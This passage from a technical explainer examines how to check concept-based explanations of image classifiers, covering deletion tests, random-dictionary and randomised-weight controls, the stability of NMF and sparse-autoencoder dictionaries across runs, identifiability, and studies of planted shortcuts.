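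For the class "Gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. The FACE paper concludes that the network relies on facial features, but this goes further than the evidence. Matching the classifier's predictions constrains only the sum of the concepts, and many dictionaries can produce nearly the same sum from different concepts. Finding out whether the network uses hair or facial features requires tests on edited images.

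FACE also concentrates importance in very few concepts. The researchers measure this with the Gini index, which equals 1 − m/25 when m of the 25 concepts are equally important and the rest have no importance. On the ResNet-34, ICE's score corresponds to about twelve equally important concepts, CRAFT's to four and FACE's to between two and three. On the MobileNetV2, FACE's score corresponds to little more than one. The researchers count this concentration as an advantage because short explanations are easier to understand. It could be a drawback for a strategy map, because a class with one dominant concept has only one colour.

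Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts, and they acknowledge that the penalty might make them harder to interpret.

### Why high deletion and insertion scores are weak evidence

Deletion and insertion tests work entirely inside the dictionary, so they can give excellent results even if the residual decided the original answer.

In FACE's version, the scores also partly repeat the reclassification check, because accuracy before any deletion is measured on the rebuilt activations. If reconstruction has already lowered accuracy to 40%, as it did for "Train" with CRAFT, deletion can lower it by at most another 40 points, and the score can't exceed 0.38. A method that preserves predictions can score higher. FACE's deletion results therefore don't independently confirm its divergence results.

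The single average concept from the running example would get a perfect deletion score, because removing it removes everything. Dictionaries score well on this test when they put most of the class evidence into one vector, whether or not that vector corresponds to anything recognisable.

Activations are least natural at the end of a deletion test and at the start of an insertion test, when they are all zero. The logits then equal the constants b, so the network gives the same output for every image.

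*Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, exchanges concepts between inputs instead of setting them to zero. The researchers split each input's activations into concept coefficients and a remaining base component. They then combined one input's base component with another's coefficients and passed the result through the detector. In 87% of cases, the detector gave the same answer as it did for the input that supplied the coefficients.

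This test includes the part that deletion ignores. If the base component decided the answer, the prediction would match that of the input that supplied this component. The 87% needs a baseline because a detector that only answers "real" or "fake" will often agree by chance. For a strategy map, an analyst could swap coefficients between images of two easily confused classes, such as lemons and oranges, using one dictionary for both. The mixtures would still be artificial, but their coefficients and residuals would have realistic sizes.

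### Random dictionaries

A score is easier to interpret when the analyst knows what a meaningless dictionary would score. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports that removing the ten most important concepts changed the prediction for 16.9% of 5,000 images, while removing ten random concepts, as a control, changed it for 1.4%.

This shows that the importance ranking is informative, but it doesn't test the concepts. When the score is a sum of contributions, removing the largest contributions lowers it more than removing random ones, and this holds for any dictionary, including one made of random directions. Testing the concepts requires a control that repeats the whole evaluation with a random dictionary, computing its coefficients and importance scores in the same way.

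Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran controls of this kind on language models. They trained some autoencoders normally. In others, they fixed the concept vectors at random values and trained only the rest, or let the vectors move only slightly from their random starting points. The results for one type of autoencoder were:

| | Normal training | Vectors near random start | Vectors fixed at random |
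|---|---|---|---|
| Success in editing the model's answers | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The nearly random dictionaries also scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on a test of interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). In this test, one language model described each concept from example texts, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate the concept. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that training found the concepts the model uses.

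Training could still change the "nearly random" vectors substantially. Korznikov and colleagues required each vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows up to 36% of its squared length to come from training. The completely fixed vectors did clearly worse at editing. In another type of autoencoder, reconstructions from fixed vectors captured 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training.

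The researchers also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known concepts, some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried captured about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true concepts, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong concepts. It is most likely to miss rare concepts, which is a concern for anyone looking for a shortcut that affects only a few images.

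*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found larger differences between learned and random dictionaries. It compared a learned dictionary of 131,072 concepts with a random one of the same size and sparsity, on tasks such as matching biomedical terms between vocabularies. The researchers stated in advance what result would make them withdraw their main claim. On the biomedical tasks, the learned dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right match near the top. The random dictionary did worse than the plain activations.

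*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares learned dictionaries with simpler methods. The researchers pushed a network's activations along directions from 15 dictionaries and measured how much of a known effect this reproduced. All 15 did better than random directions of the same length, which reproduced 13.4%. But only two did better than a direction computed with a single subtraction, the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. A dictionary's reconstruction error did not predict how well it would do.

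The dictionaries behind most strategy maps are far smaller. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will lie close to something useful by luck, but 25 random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions capture only about 1% of an activation's squared length on average, so almost any method would beat them. A harder control for NMF is to use the activations of 25 randomly chosen crops as the concept vectors. These vectors are non-negative and realistic, and they already contain whatever is typical of the class. If CRAFT's concepts don't preserve the decision better than 25 random crops, the factorisation has added little by this measure.

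### Randomised weights

The earlier "chain saw" example is another kind of control, which Fel, Picard and colleagues adapted from research on heatmaps. When the ResNet50V2 had trained weights, CRAFT's concepts for the class included the engine, the saw blade and the tree trunk. When it had random weights, CRAFT grouped crops mainly by colour.

Passing this check shows that the concepts depend on what the network learned. If the untrained network had also produced groups of engines and blades, the groups would have come from the photographs and the extraction procedure. The check doesn't show that the concepts preserve the decision or that the network uses each of them separately. It also relies on comparing a few concepts from one class by eye.

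This result is a reason to be especially cautious about colour concepts. If a trained network's map has a group that people would name "yellow", an untrained network might produce much the same group. An analyst can test this by extracting concepts from both networks on the same crops and checking whether any concept from the untrained network has high coefficients on the crops where "yellow" does. Comparing the concept vectors directly would not work, because the two networks' activation spaces are unrelated.

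A colour group that also appears in the untrained network may still affect the trained network's decision, since training can attach class weights to patterns that were there from the start. Evidence that it does must come from the concept's contribution to the logit, because the group exists even without training.

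## Checking that a second run gives the same concepts

The checks in the previous section test one dictionary at a time, and many different dictionaries may pass them all equally well. In that case, another run might have divided the same espresso photographs into different groups.

### Why two runs can differ

NMF's alternating search stops at a local minimum, so different starting guesses can lead to different dictionaries. A better search would not fully solve this, because two dictionaries can also rebuild the activations equally well. The first two images of the running example have the activations (4, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2), and both of the following dictionaries rebuild them exactly:

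| | (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of image 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Coefficients of image 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Contributions to the logit, image 1 | 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Contributions to the logit, image 2 | 4 and 3 | 0 and 7 |

The network is the same for both maps, and so is the logit of image 2, which is 7, but the image takes the colour of concept 1 on one map and concept 2 on the other. Any vector (s, 2 − s, 1) with s between 0 and 1 can serve as the second concept, and concept 2 is the leading concept in image 2 when s is above 0.22.

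The second vector can shift like this because both images contain concept 1. If every image that contains concept 2 also contains concept 1, NMF can add part of concept 1's vector to concept 2's, lower concept 1's coefficients to compensate, and still rebuild the same activations. In an espresso dictionary, this could happen to foam and coffee, since foam rarely appears without coffee.

The third image, (0, 4, 3), has very little of concept 1 and rules out the second dictionary, whose closest approximation is (2.33, 2.33, 2.33). Its squared error is 8.67, compared with 0.67 for the first dictionary. Reclassification would not have caught this, because the second dictionary's approximation keeps image 3 in its original class, while the first dictionary's moves it to the rival class.

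Mathematicians call a factorisation identifiable if it has only one solution, apart from the order of the concepts and the lengths of their vectors. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) reviews conditions that guarantee this. The simplest, separability, requires that each concept have at least one image containing only that concept. If the third activation had been (0, 4, 2), which contains only concept 2, the first dictionary would have been the only exact solution.

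A full guarantee requires a condition of this kind on both the concept vectors and the coefficients, and *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets don't have separability in both. A weaker condition, which *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains geometrically, still requires each concept to be entirely absent from some images. If every image of a class shares a pattern, such as the head in pictures of dogs, the condition fails. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) says it is unlikely that the concept vectors and the coefficients both meet even the weaker condition in practice.

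These theorems also assume an exact reconstruction, but with about 20 concepts for a ResNet50, the residual is more than half as long as the activation. Theory therefore doesn't guarantee that an espresso dictionary is the only one possible, and an analyst has to test whether it is.

### Running the check

1. Draw several subsets of the class's images and extract a dictionary of the same size from each, with a new random start every time.
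2. Compute the cosine distance between every concept vector in one dictionary and every vector in another. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle.
3. Pair up the concepts with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. If each concept simply took its nearest neighbour, two concepts could share a partner and hide the fact that one had disappeared.
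4. Report the distance of each pair as well as the average.
5. Score a new set of images with both dictionaries and count how often the most important concept in one run is the partner of the most important concept in the other.

Changing only the random seed may test very little. *FACE*, for example, starts its factorisation from a singular value decomposition of the activations, so a second run on the same images starts from practically the same point. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which extracts 15 concepts per class from images of real and faked faces, repeated each extraction with three seeds but notes that they add no variation because its starting point is fixed. The differences it reports must therefore come from the other settings it varied. The top five matched pairs of concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and the top ten 0.94, but all 15 averaged 0.84. The last five pairs must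 have averaged about 0.66, and an analyst who looked only at the top five would miss this weaker match.

The two dictionaries in the table above show why the fifth step matters. Their first concepts are identical and their second concepts are 0.23 apart. The average distance is only 0.11, but one of the two images still changes colour.

Agreement on colours needs a correction for chance. On the lemon map, peel texture ranks first in 90% of the images. Two runs that each gave peel texture's colour to a random 90% would agree, on average, on at least 81% of the images. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, makes this correction by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance.

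### The 2023 scores

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared dictionaries from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the concepts with the Hungarian algorithm and published the average distances. Lower is better:

| | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

(The paper's text calls the measure cosine similarity, but it describes K-means and NMF as the most stable methods, so the numbers must be distances.)

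PCA's result could come from small differences between samples. PCA normally has a unique solution for a given set of activations, but when two directions have nearly the same variance, a slightly different sample can rotate both of them. The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, so two identical directions with opposite signs would have counted as 2 apart unless the comparison corrected for this. The description of the test doesn't mention a correction.

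NMF's 0.14 for the ResNet50 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees between matched concepts. Because 0.14 is an average, all the concepts may have shifted by roughly that much, or most may have stayed the same while a few changed completely. The second case would be easier to handle in a strategy map, because the analyst could mark the few unreliable colours. A score of 0.14 can't guarantee a stable map, since half the images changed colour in the invented example, where the score was only 0.11.

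### Sparse autoencoders and shared starting points

Sparse autoencoders can vary widely between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 concepts on the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the concepts recurred when they changed the random seed. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found a similar problem in vision models. They compared two TopK autoencoders with 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, and the matched vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run (cosine similarity 0.58).

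The archetypal autoencoder is meant to make concepts more consistent between runs. It makes every concept vector a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In practice, it averages 32,000 K-means centres rather than all of ImageNet's activations, and a relaxed version lets each vector move a short distance from that average. The relaxed version raised the average cosine to 0.93, about as high as two variants of NMF. It also captured 89% of the variation in the activations, as much as the ordinary autoencoder, while the NMF variants captured 67% and 55%.

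Fel, Lubana and colleagues argue that tying a vector to the data stops it from drifting arbitrarily far during training. They also prove a limit on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but it is too loose to support the argument. For 10,000 activations of length 1, the limit allows a typical concept to move by 200 between two runs on the same data, although any two averages of such activations are at most 2 apart.

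Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, offer a different explanation for the high scores. In the published code, each concept starts at one of the K-means centres, and every run uses the same centres. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins, and they may agree at the end only because they have not moved far. To test this, Brzozowski and Chung used the example that Fel, Lubana and colleagues had published with their code, which trains on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits:

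| | Distance between runs | Share of variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal autoencoder, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start agreed best, so the archetypal restriction wasn't needed for the agreement and in this case reduced it.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data favour a particular answer. They measured stabilisation on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Archetypal dictionaries with random starts began 0.88 apart and were about 0.35 apart after training on 50 million tokens. Ordinary dictionaries ended up only 0.17 apart.

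This is a convincing objection to the original comparison, but it doesn't show that the restriction never helps. The vision experiment covers only one class, whereas Fel, Lubana and colleagues used all of ImageNet. It also tests only one set of hyperparameters and omits the most informative case, an archetypal autoencoder with random starts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues also report a similar trend when they changed 5 or 10% of the data, but they don't say whether they recomputed the K-means centres. Recomputing them would have made the starting points differ. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have posted a reply on arXiv.

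What counts as a separate run may also affect other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less consistent than ReLU ones, while Song and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung discuss the latter work and do not resolve the disagreement, but point out that such comparisons are sensitive to which sources of randomness change between runs.

A shared start still helps reproduce a published map, just as a fixed seed helps reproduce a UMAP layout. This objection applies less to the 2023 scores for NMF, because the images changed between runs. However, the paper doesn't report how NMF was started, and even starts computed separately from each subset could be similar.

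### When unrelated concepts look alike

Cosine distance also has a weakness, as Brzozowski and Chung point out. It depends on angles measured from the origin, so if all activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small even when the activations differ in important ways. For DINOv2, the cosine between different K-means centres averaged 0.30. Subtracting the average activation from the data reduced this to practically zero. In the running example, the same step changes the cosine between images 1 and 3 from 0.27 to −0.99.

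Fel, Lubana and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Another measurement in the original paper suggests that the archetypal vectors do share a common direction. Their "stable rank" is 5.9, so a single direction accounts for 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK autoencoder. Fel, Lubana and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but it also makes a similar-looking partner easier to find for any concept.

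The same weakness affects the 2023 scores. A ResNet50's activations have no negative entries, and neither do the concept vectors from NMF or K-means, so the cosine between two concept vectors can't be negative. The typical cosine between unrelated vectors depends on how their entries are distributed. For two vectors of 2,048 independent random entries from an exponential distribution, it is close to 0.5. On that assumption, unrelated vectors would have a distance of about 0.5, and NMF's 0.14 would still be better than chance, but by less than if unrelated vectors had a distance of 1.

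K-means is probably affected more. Its centres are averages of activations from a single class, so they all contain much of what is typical of that class. In the running example, the two K-means centres, (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 3), are 0.47 apart, while the two NMF concepts are 0.8 apart. PCA directions can have entries of either sign, and unrelated ones are usually nearly at right angles to each other. The three methods therefore have different chance levels, which may explain part of the lead K-means and NMF have over PCA.

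For NMF, it is better to measure the chance level directly than to subtract the average activation. NMF needs non-negative data, which rules out subtracting the average beforehand, and subtracting it from the finished concept vectors would make the result depend on their arbitrary lengths. The analyst can instead take the activations of 25 random crops from each subset, match them in the same way as the concepts, and compare the two distances. A distance of 0.14 between the concepts would mean little if the random crops were 0.2 apart, but it would be strong evidence that the concepts match if the crops were 0.6 apart. *CPG-PAD* reports such a baseline, a similarity of 5.5% for random vectors.

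### Matching directions with different coefficients

Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still describe the same image differently. Suppose the dictionary contains all three vectors from the earlier example, (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Image 2 then equals both the sum of the first two and twice the third. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this can happen even when an autoencoder always learns the same dictionary. They therefore recommend comparing the coefficients as well as the vectors. They also show that the coefficients are nearly determined if the vectors for concepts that occur together are distinct enough, which roughly means close to perpendicular.

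A CRAFT dictionary usually avoids this problem. It has 25 vectors of 2,048 entries each, and as long as no vector is a combination of the others, each activation has only one best set of coefficients. The problem mainly affects large shared dictionaries.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched concepts from two autoencoders have similar effects on the output of the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a concept from the activations at one layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the matched concept from the second autoencoder. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions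 or when Li shuffled the matches.

Li also gives a cheaper test, which compares what two matched concepts add to the activations:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two concept vectors, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across all image patches, and r is the size of the second set of coefficients relative to the first. The error is zero only if all three are 1, and Li chose to accept pairs with an error of at most 0.25. A pair with NMF's seemingly high average cosine of 0.86 would narrowly fail even if its coefficients matched perfectly, because its error would be at least 1 − 0.86², or 0.26.

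For a strategy map at the penultimate layer, the natural quantity to compare between runs is the contribution uᵢ(vᵢ · w) that each matched concept makes to each image's logit. If an analyst plots one run's contributions against the other's, the points for a reliable concept should lie close to the diagonal.

If a concept has no counterpart in the second run, that run may have split it or blended it with another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that single concepts vary between runs while the spaces they span recur. In the first example in this section, both dictionaries span the same plane, and each dictionary's two concepts together contribute 7 to image 2. An analyst who can't decide between "foam" and "foam with coffee" could therefore merge the unstable concepts into one colour and report their combined contribution. The map would lose only detail that depended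 on the run.

### When the data determine the right concepts

Two runs can agree and both be wrong. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask when a method is certain to recover the concepts that actually generated the images. They assume that each concept has its own direction in activation space, and derive the following conditions:

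| Method | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|
| PCA | The concepts are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie at right angles in activation space |
| Independent component analysis | The concepts are statistically independent, and at most one has a bell-shaped distribution |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Each concept changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | The concepts' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary between images |

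The first two methods rely on how often concepts occur together, which is a problem for photographs. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet50 that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Pictures of jack-o'-lanterns usually have dark backgrounds, so darkness and pumpkins are correlated, and a method that assumes they are independent may mix them up.

Leemann and colleagues introduce the last two methods, which allow correlated concepts but require each one to affect the pixels in a distinct way. The varying strengths in the last row matter because if "left sky" and "right sky" always affect their pixels equally, as in a plain sky, the data fit "upper sky" and "lower sky" just as well.

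Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on a classifier of simple computer-generated scenes with six known components, such as the colour of the floor. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each discovered concept corresponds to exactly one component. Independent component analysis scored 0.65 when the components were uncorrelated. When two were correlated, the best method, disjoint mechanisms, scored between 0.39 and 0.44. Recovery was therefore far from complete even in these simple scenes. They acknowledge that real images rarely meet their conditions strictly and note that ACE has no such guarantee.

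Fel, Lubana and colleagues ran a different test with known answers. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object got its own concept. For a ResNet50, the archetypal autoencoder was right 96% of the time and the ordinary TopK autoencoder 82%. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the ordinary autoencoder's result is weaker than it sounds. The archetypal version's advantage on this test doesn't depend on agreement between runs. Testing an ordinary autoencoder that started from the same K-means centres would show whether the restriction or the starting point explains the advantage.

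### What agreement between runs is evidence of

If independent runs on different images keep finding the same concept, that concept probably reflects a pattern in the activations rather than an accident of the starting point or the sample. But the classifier may not use it. The grass in the St Bernard example could return in every run with a cosine of 1 and still add nothing to the logit.

A concept that does not recur may still matter. Suppose a watermark appears in 1% of a class's photographs and strongly raises the score when present. A subset of 1,000 images would contain about ten examples, and some runs would probably leave the watermark in the residual. An analyst looking for shortcuts should therefore inspect concepts that appeared only once before discarding them.

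## Checking whether the classifier relies on what the map names

Suppose a strategy map for "basketball" has a large group of images in which a concept labelled "jersey" contributes most to the score. The measurement behind this group is that a certain direction in activation space raises the basketball logit. Someone who reads the map will probably conclude that the network recognises basketball partly by the players' jerseys and would do worse without them. That conclusion needs three further things to be true:

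1. The direction responds to jerseys. It could instead respond to large printed numbers, shiny fabric or bare arms, which all appear in crops of jerseys.
2. It responds to the jerseys rather than to something that accompanies them. If nearly all the jerseys in the photographs are in sports halls, the direction may partly respond to the floor and the lighting.
3. The network's answer depends on the jerseys. Other cues may be enough without them.

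To see how the third step can fail, suppose "basketball" leads "volleyball" by 4 in some photograph. The jerseys contribute 3 to this lead, the ball contributes 3, and everything else takes away 2. Removing either the jerseys or the ball lowers the lead to 1, so the prediction is still "basketball". Removing both lowers it to −2, and the prediction changes to "volleyball". An analyst who removed one cue at a time and looked only at the prediction would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. The network may also respond more strongly to the ball once the jerseys are gone, in which case removing the jerseys would lower the lead by less than 3.

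Cues that occur together cause trouble even for networks trained to recognise named concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a 2024 experiment by Raman and colleagues on concept bottleneck models. When the researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, the models still output certain values for it. These values must have come from the rest of the image or from what is typical in the training data.

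### What ACE's tests on images show

ACE ranked jerseys above the ball by TCAV score, which ignores how much a concept raises the logit. The ranking therefore doesn't show that jerseys contribute more than the ball.

Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of 50 training images. This explains how a network could have learned to use jerseys, but it also makes it hard to check on the same photographs whether the network relies on them. If the proportion holds for the whole class, only about 50 of its roughly 1,300 training images show basketball without a jersey.

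However, a common pattern doesn't necessarily get a high score. Asphalt is always present in images of police vans, but ACE rated it unimportant and the lettering "Police" important. This makes sense, because asphalt is just as common under other vehicles.

ACE's definition of importance is stricter than its score. Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if its presence is necessary for the correct prediction. To test the ranking, they took 1,000 validation images from their 100 classes, cut them into segments and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then removed concepts from the images, or added them, in order of importance:

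- Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.
- The top five concepts alone were enough to reach about 80% of the original accuracy.

They also ran both tests with the concepts in random and in reverse order for comparison. These tests check more directly than deletion tests in activation space whether the classifier relies on what the map names, because the whole network processes an altered picture and no residual is left out.

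The first result shows that the five concepts together are necessary for most of these images, but not that any single one is. Five concepts can also cover most of an object, and it would be surprising if a network still recognised a police van without its tyres, lettering and windows. Removing concepts also leaves holes in the picture, which can themselves cause misclassifications. Removing concepts in random order partly controls for this, but the top concepts may cover a larger area than random ones.

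Ghorbani and colleagues went further in testing whether the concepts are sufficient for the network to recognise a class. For each class, they made 100 collages by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network recognised more than 80% of the collages for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Scattered pieces of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", and collages with jerseys were enough for "basketball".

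The collages are good evidence that the network often doesn't need the parts to be arranged sensibly. They are weaker evidence that it relies on jerseys, because each collage contained four concepts and the segments came from real basketball pictures, so a jersey segment may have included an arm or a strip of the hall. Even if jerseys are sufficient for the network to recognise basketball, they may not be necessary, since it might also recognise a game in which everyone wears plain T-shirts.

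### Crops that the network assigns to other classes

A collage test is less convincing if the network already recognises the class in a single piece. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) ruled this out in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. They weighted a ResNet50's activations by how much they supported each class, then used NMF to extract four concepts per class. For each concept, they searched 11.5 million crops of training images for the closest match among those the network assigned to a different class. They then stacked the four crops into one image and had the network classify it.

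The network gave the original class for 911 of the 1,000 classes. For basketball, it classified the four crops separately as a jack-o'-lantern, a volleyball (twice) and a horizontal bar, but it classified their combination as basketball with a probability of 0.96. With just two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, the probability of basketball was 0.87. Herdt and Otero Baguer regard this as a bias, since neither crop should be enough to identify basketball. This result, from a different network, supports ACE's finding.

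The effect has a simple explanation. Because a ResNet50 averages over positions, the logits of the stacked image are roughly the averages of the logits of the four crops. Suppose they were as follows:

| | Basketball | Jack-o'-lantern | Volleyball | Horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Crop 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Crop 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Crop 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

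Basketball comes second in every crop but first in the average, because the top class varies between crops. The test therefore confirms that each crop contains evidence for basketball. It doesn't show what in the crop provides that evidence, so a wrongly named concept could pass just as easily.

The test can also reveal a failed explanation. The concepts for the Alaskan malamute, a sled dog that closely resembles the Siberian husky, mostly showed dog faces. A ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes to images gave the combined crops a probability of 0.26 for malamute and 0.42 for husky, so the concepts captured what the two breeds have in common.

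Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore looked for concepts that separate the two breeds. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations that supported "malamute" from activations that supported "husky", and kept only the activations on the malamute side. The network gave the combined crops from the new concepts a probability of 0.81 for malamute. Three of the four new concepts showed grass, which suggested that the network might mistake a husky on a lawn for a malamute.

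They then tested this by pasting a patch of grass into the lower right corner of 128 training images that the network had classified as huskies. As a control, they pasted a black patch into the same place. The table shows the average probabilities; the ratios are calculated from them.

| | Husky | Malamute | Malamute divided by husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.48 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.50 |
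| Grass patch | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| Crop of a malamute's tail | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.96 |
| Crop of a malamute's head | 0.444 | 0.325 | 0.73 |

The control matters because covering a corner with the black patch lowered both probabilities but hardly changed their ratio, while grass clearly moved the network towards "malamute". The head made the network more confident of both breeds, as expected of a feature they share.

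The grass effect is real but small. Even with the patch, the average probability of "husky" remained higher, and the averages don't show how many of the 128 answers changed. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of grass from that of the colour green. A patch of green fabric would have been a useful second control.

### Shortcuts that researchers plant

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which cues a network uses. Researchers can get around this by adding a cue to the training images of one class, so that they know the right answer in advance.

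In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They checked that each network used its cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the class associated with the cue, they counted the network as relying on it. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they counted the network as sound.

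One study tested heatmaps, TCAV and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It compared sound networks with networks that used a hospital tag, stripes or blur as a shortcut. When tested directly for these cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. The TCAV scores for ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly between the sound networks and those with a shortcut, so an analyst who didn't think to test for a hospital tag would have had no warning from these scores.

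Heatmaps also often highlighted the tag in X-rays even when the network did not use it, probably because a sharp-edged tag stands out in any picture. TCAV was less prone to this error.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

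| Explanation | No warning, sound network | No warning, shortcut | Warning, sound network | Warning, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the network with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. People without a warning who saw heatmaps or TCAV did give the network with the shortcut a median rating one point lower than they gave the sound one. But that rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and would probably not have stopped anyone from using the network.

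*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a score for comparing types of explanation by how well they do this. Such comparisons between networks with and without a shortcut are useful for evaluating methods, but an analyst with a single classifier has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

It is unclear how far these results apply to strategy maps. Adebayo and colleagues tested concepts that people had named beforehand, whereas the concepts in a strategy map come from the images. If the tagged X-rays are among those images, the tag could appear as a concept even if nobody suspected it. SPACE revealed the mould marks on the metal castings in this way, although a domain expert had to explain them. But a blurred background might go unnoticed in crops, because blur is common in photographs.

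### The choice of example images

Explanations of the same network can also differ because of the pictures analysts use to find or name its concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet18, which recognises 365 kinds of scene.

One method describes a class by the labelled objects that best predict the network's answer. For "hockey arena", it returned grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k image collection, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, which labels single neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two collections. One of these neurons was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

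The TCAV result matters most for strategy maps. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", from each collection. The vectors recognised their concepts fairly well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Many different directions can therefore separate pictures with a ceiling from pictures without one. Likewise, finding a direction that detects jerseys doesn't establish that the network uses this direction, or jerseys at all, to recognise basketball.

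The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those from ADE20k. The researchers recommend using pictures similar to the network's training images. A strategy map usually meets this condition because its concepts come from images of the class itself. But unrelated features can also occur together in these images. If every basketball picture shows an indoor match, no factorisation can reliably separate the jerseys from the hall.

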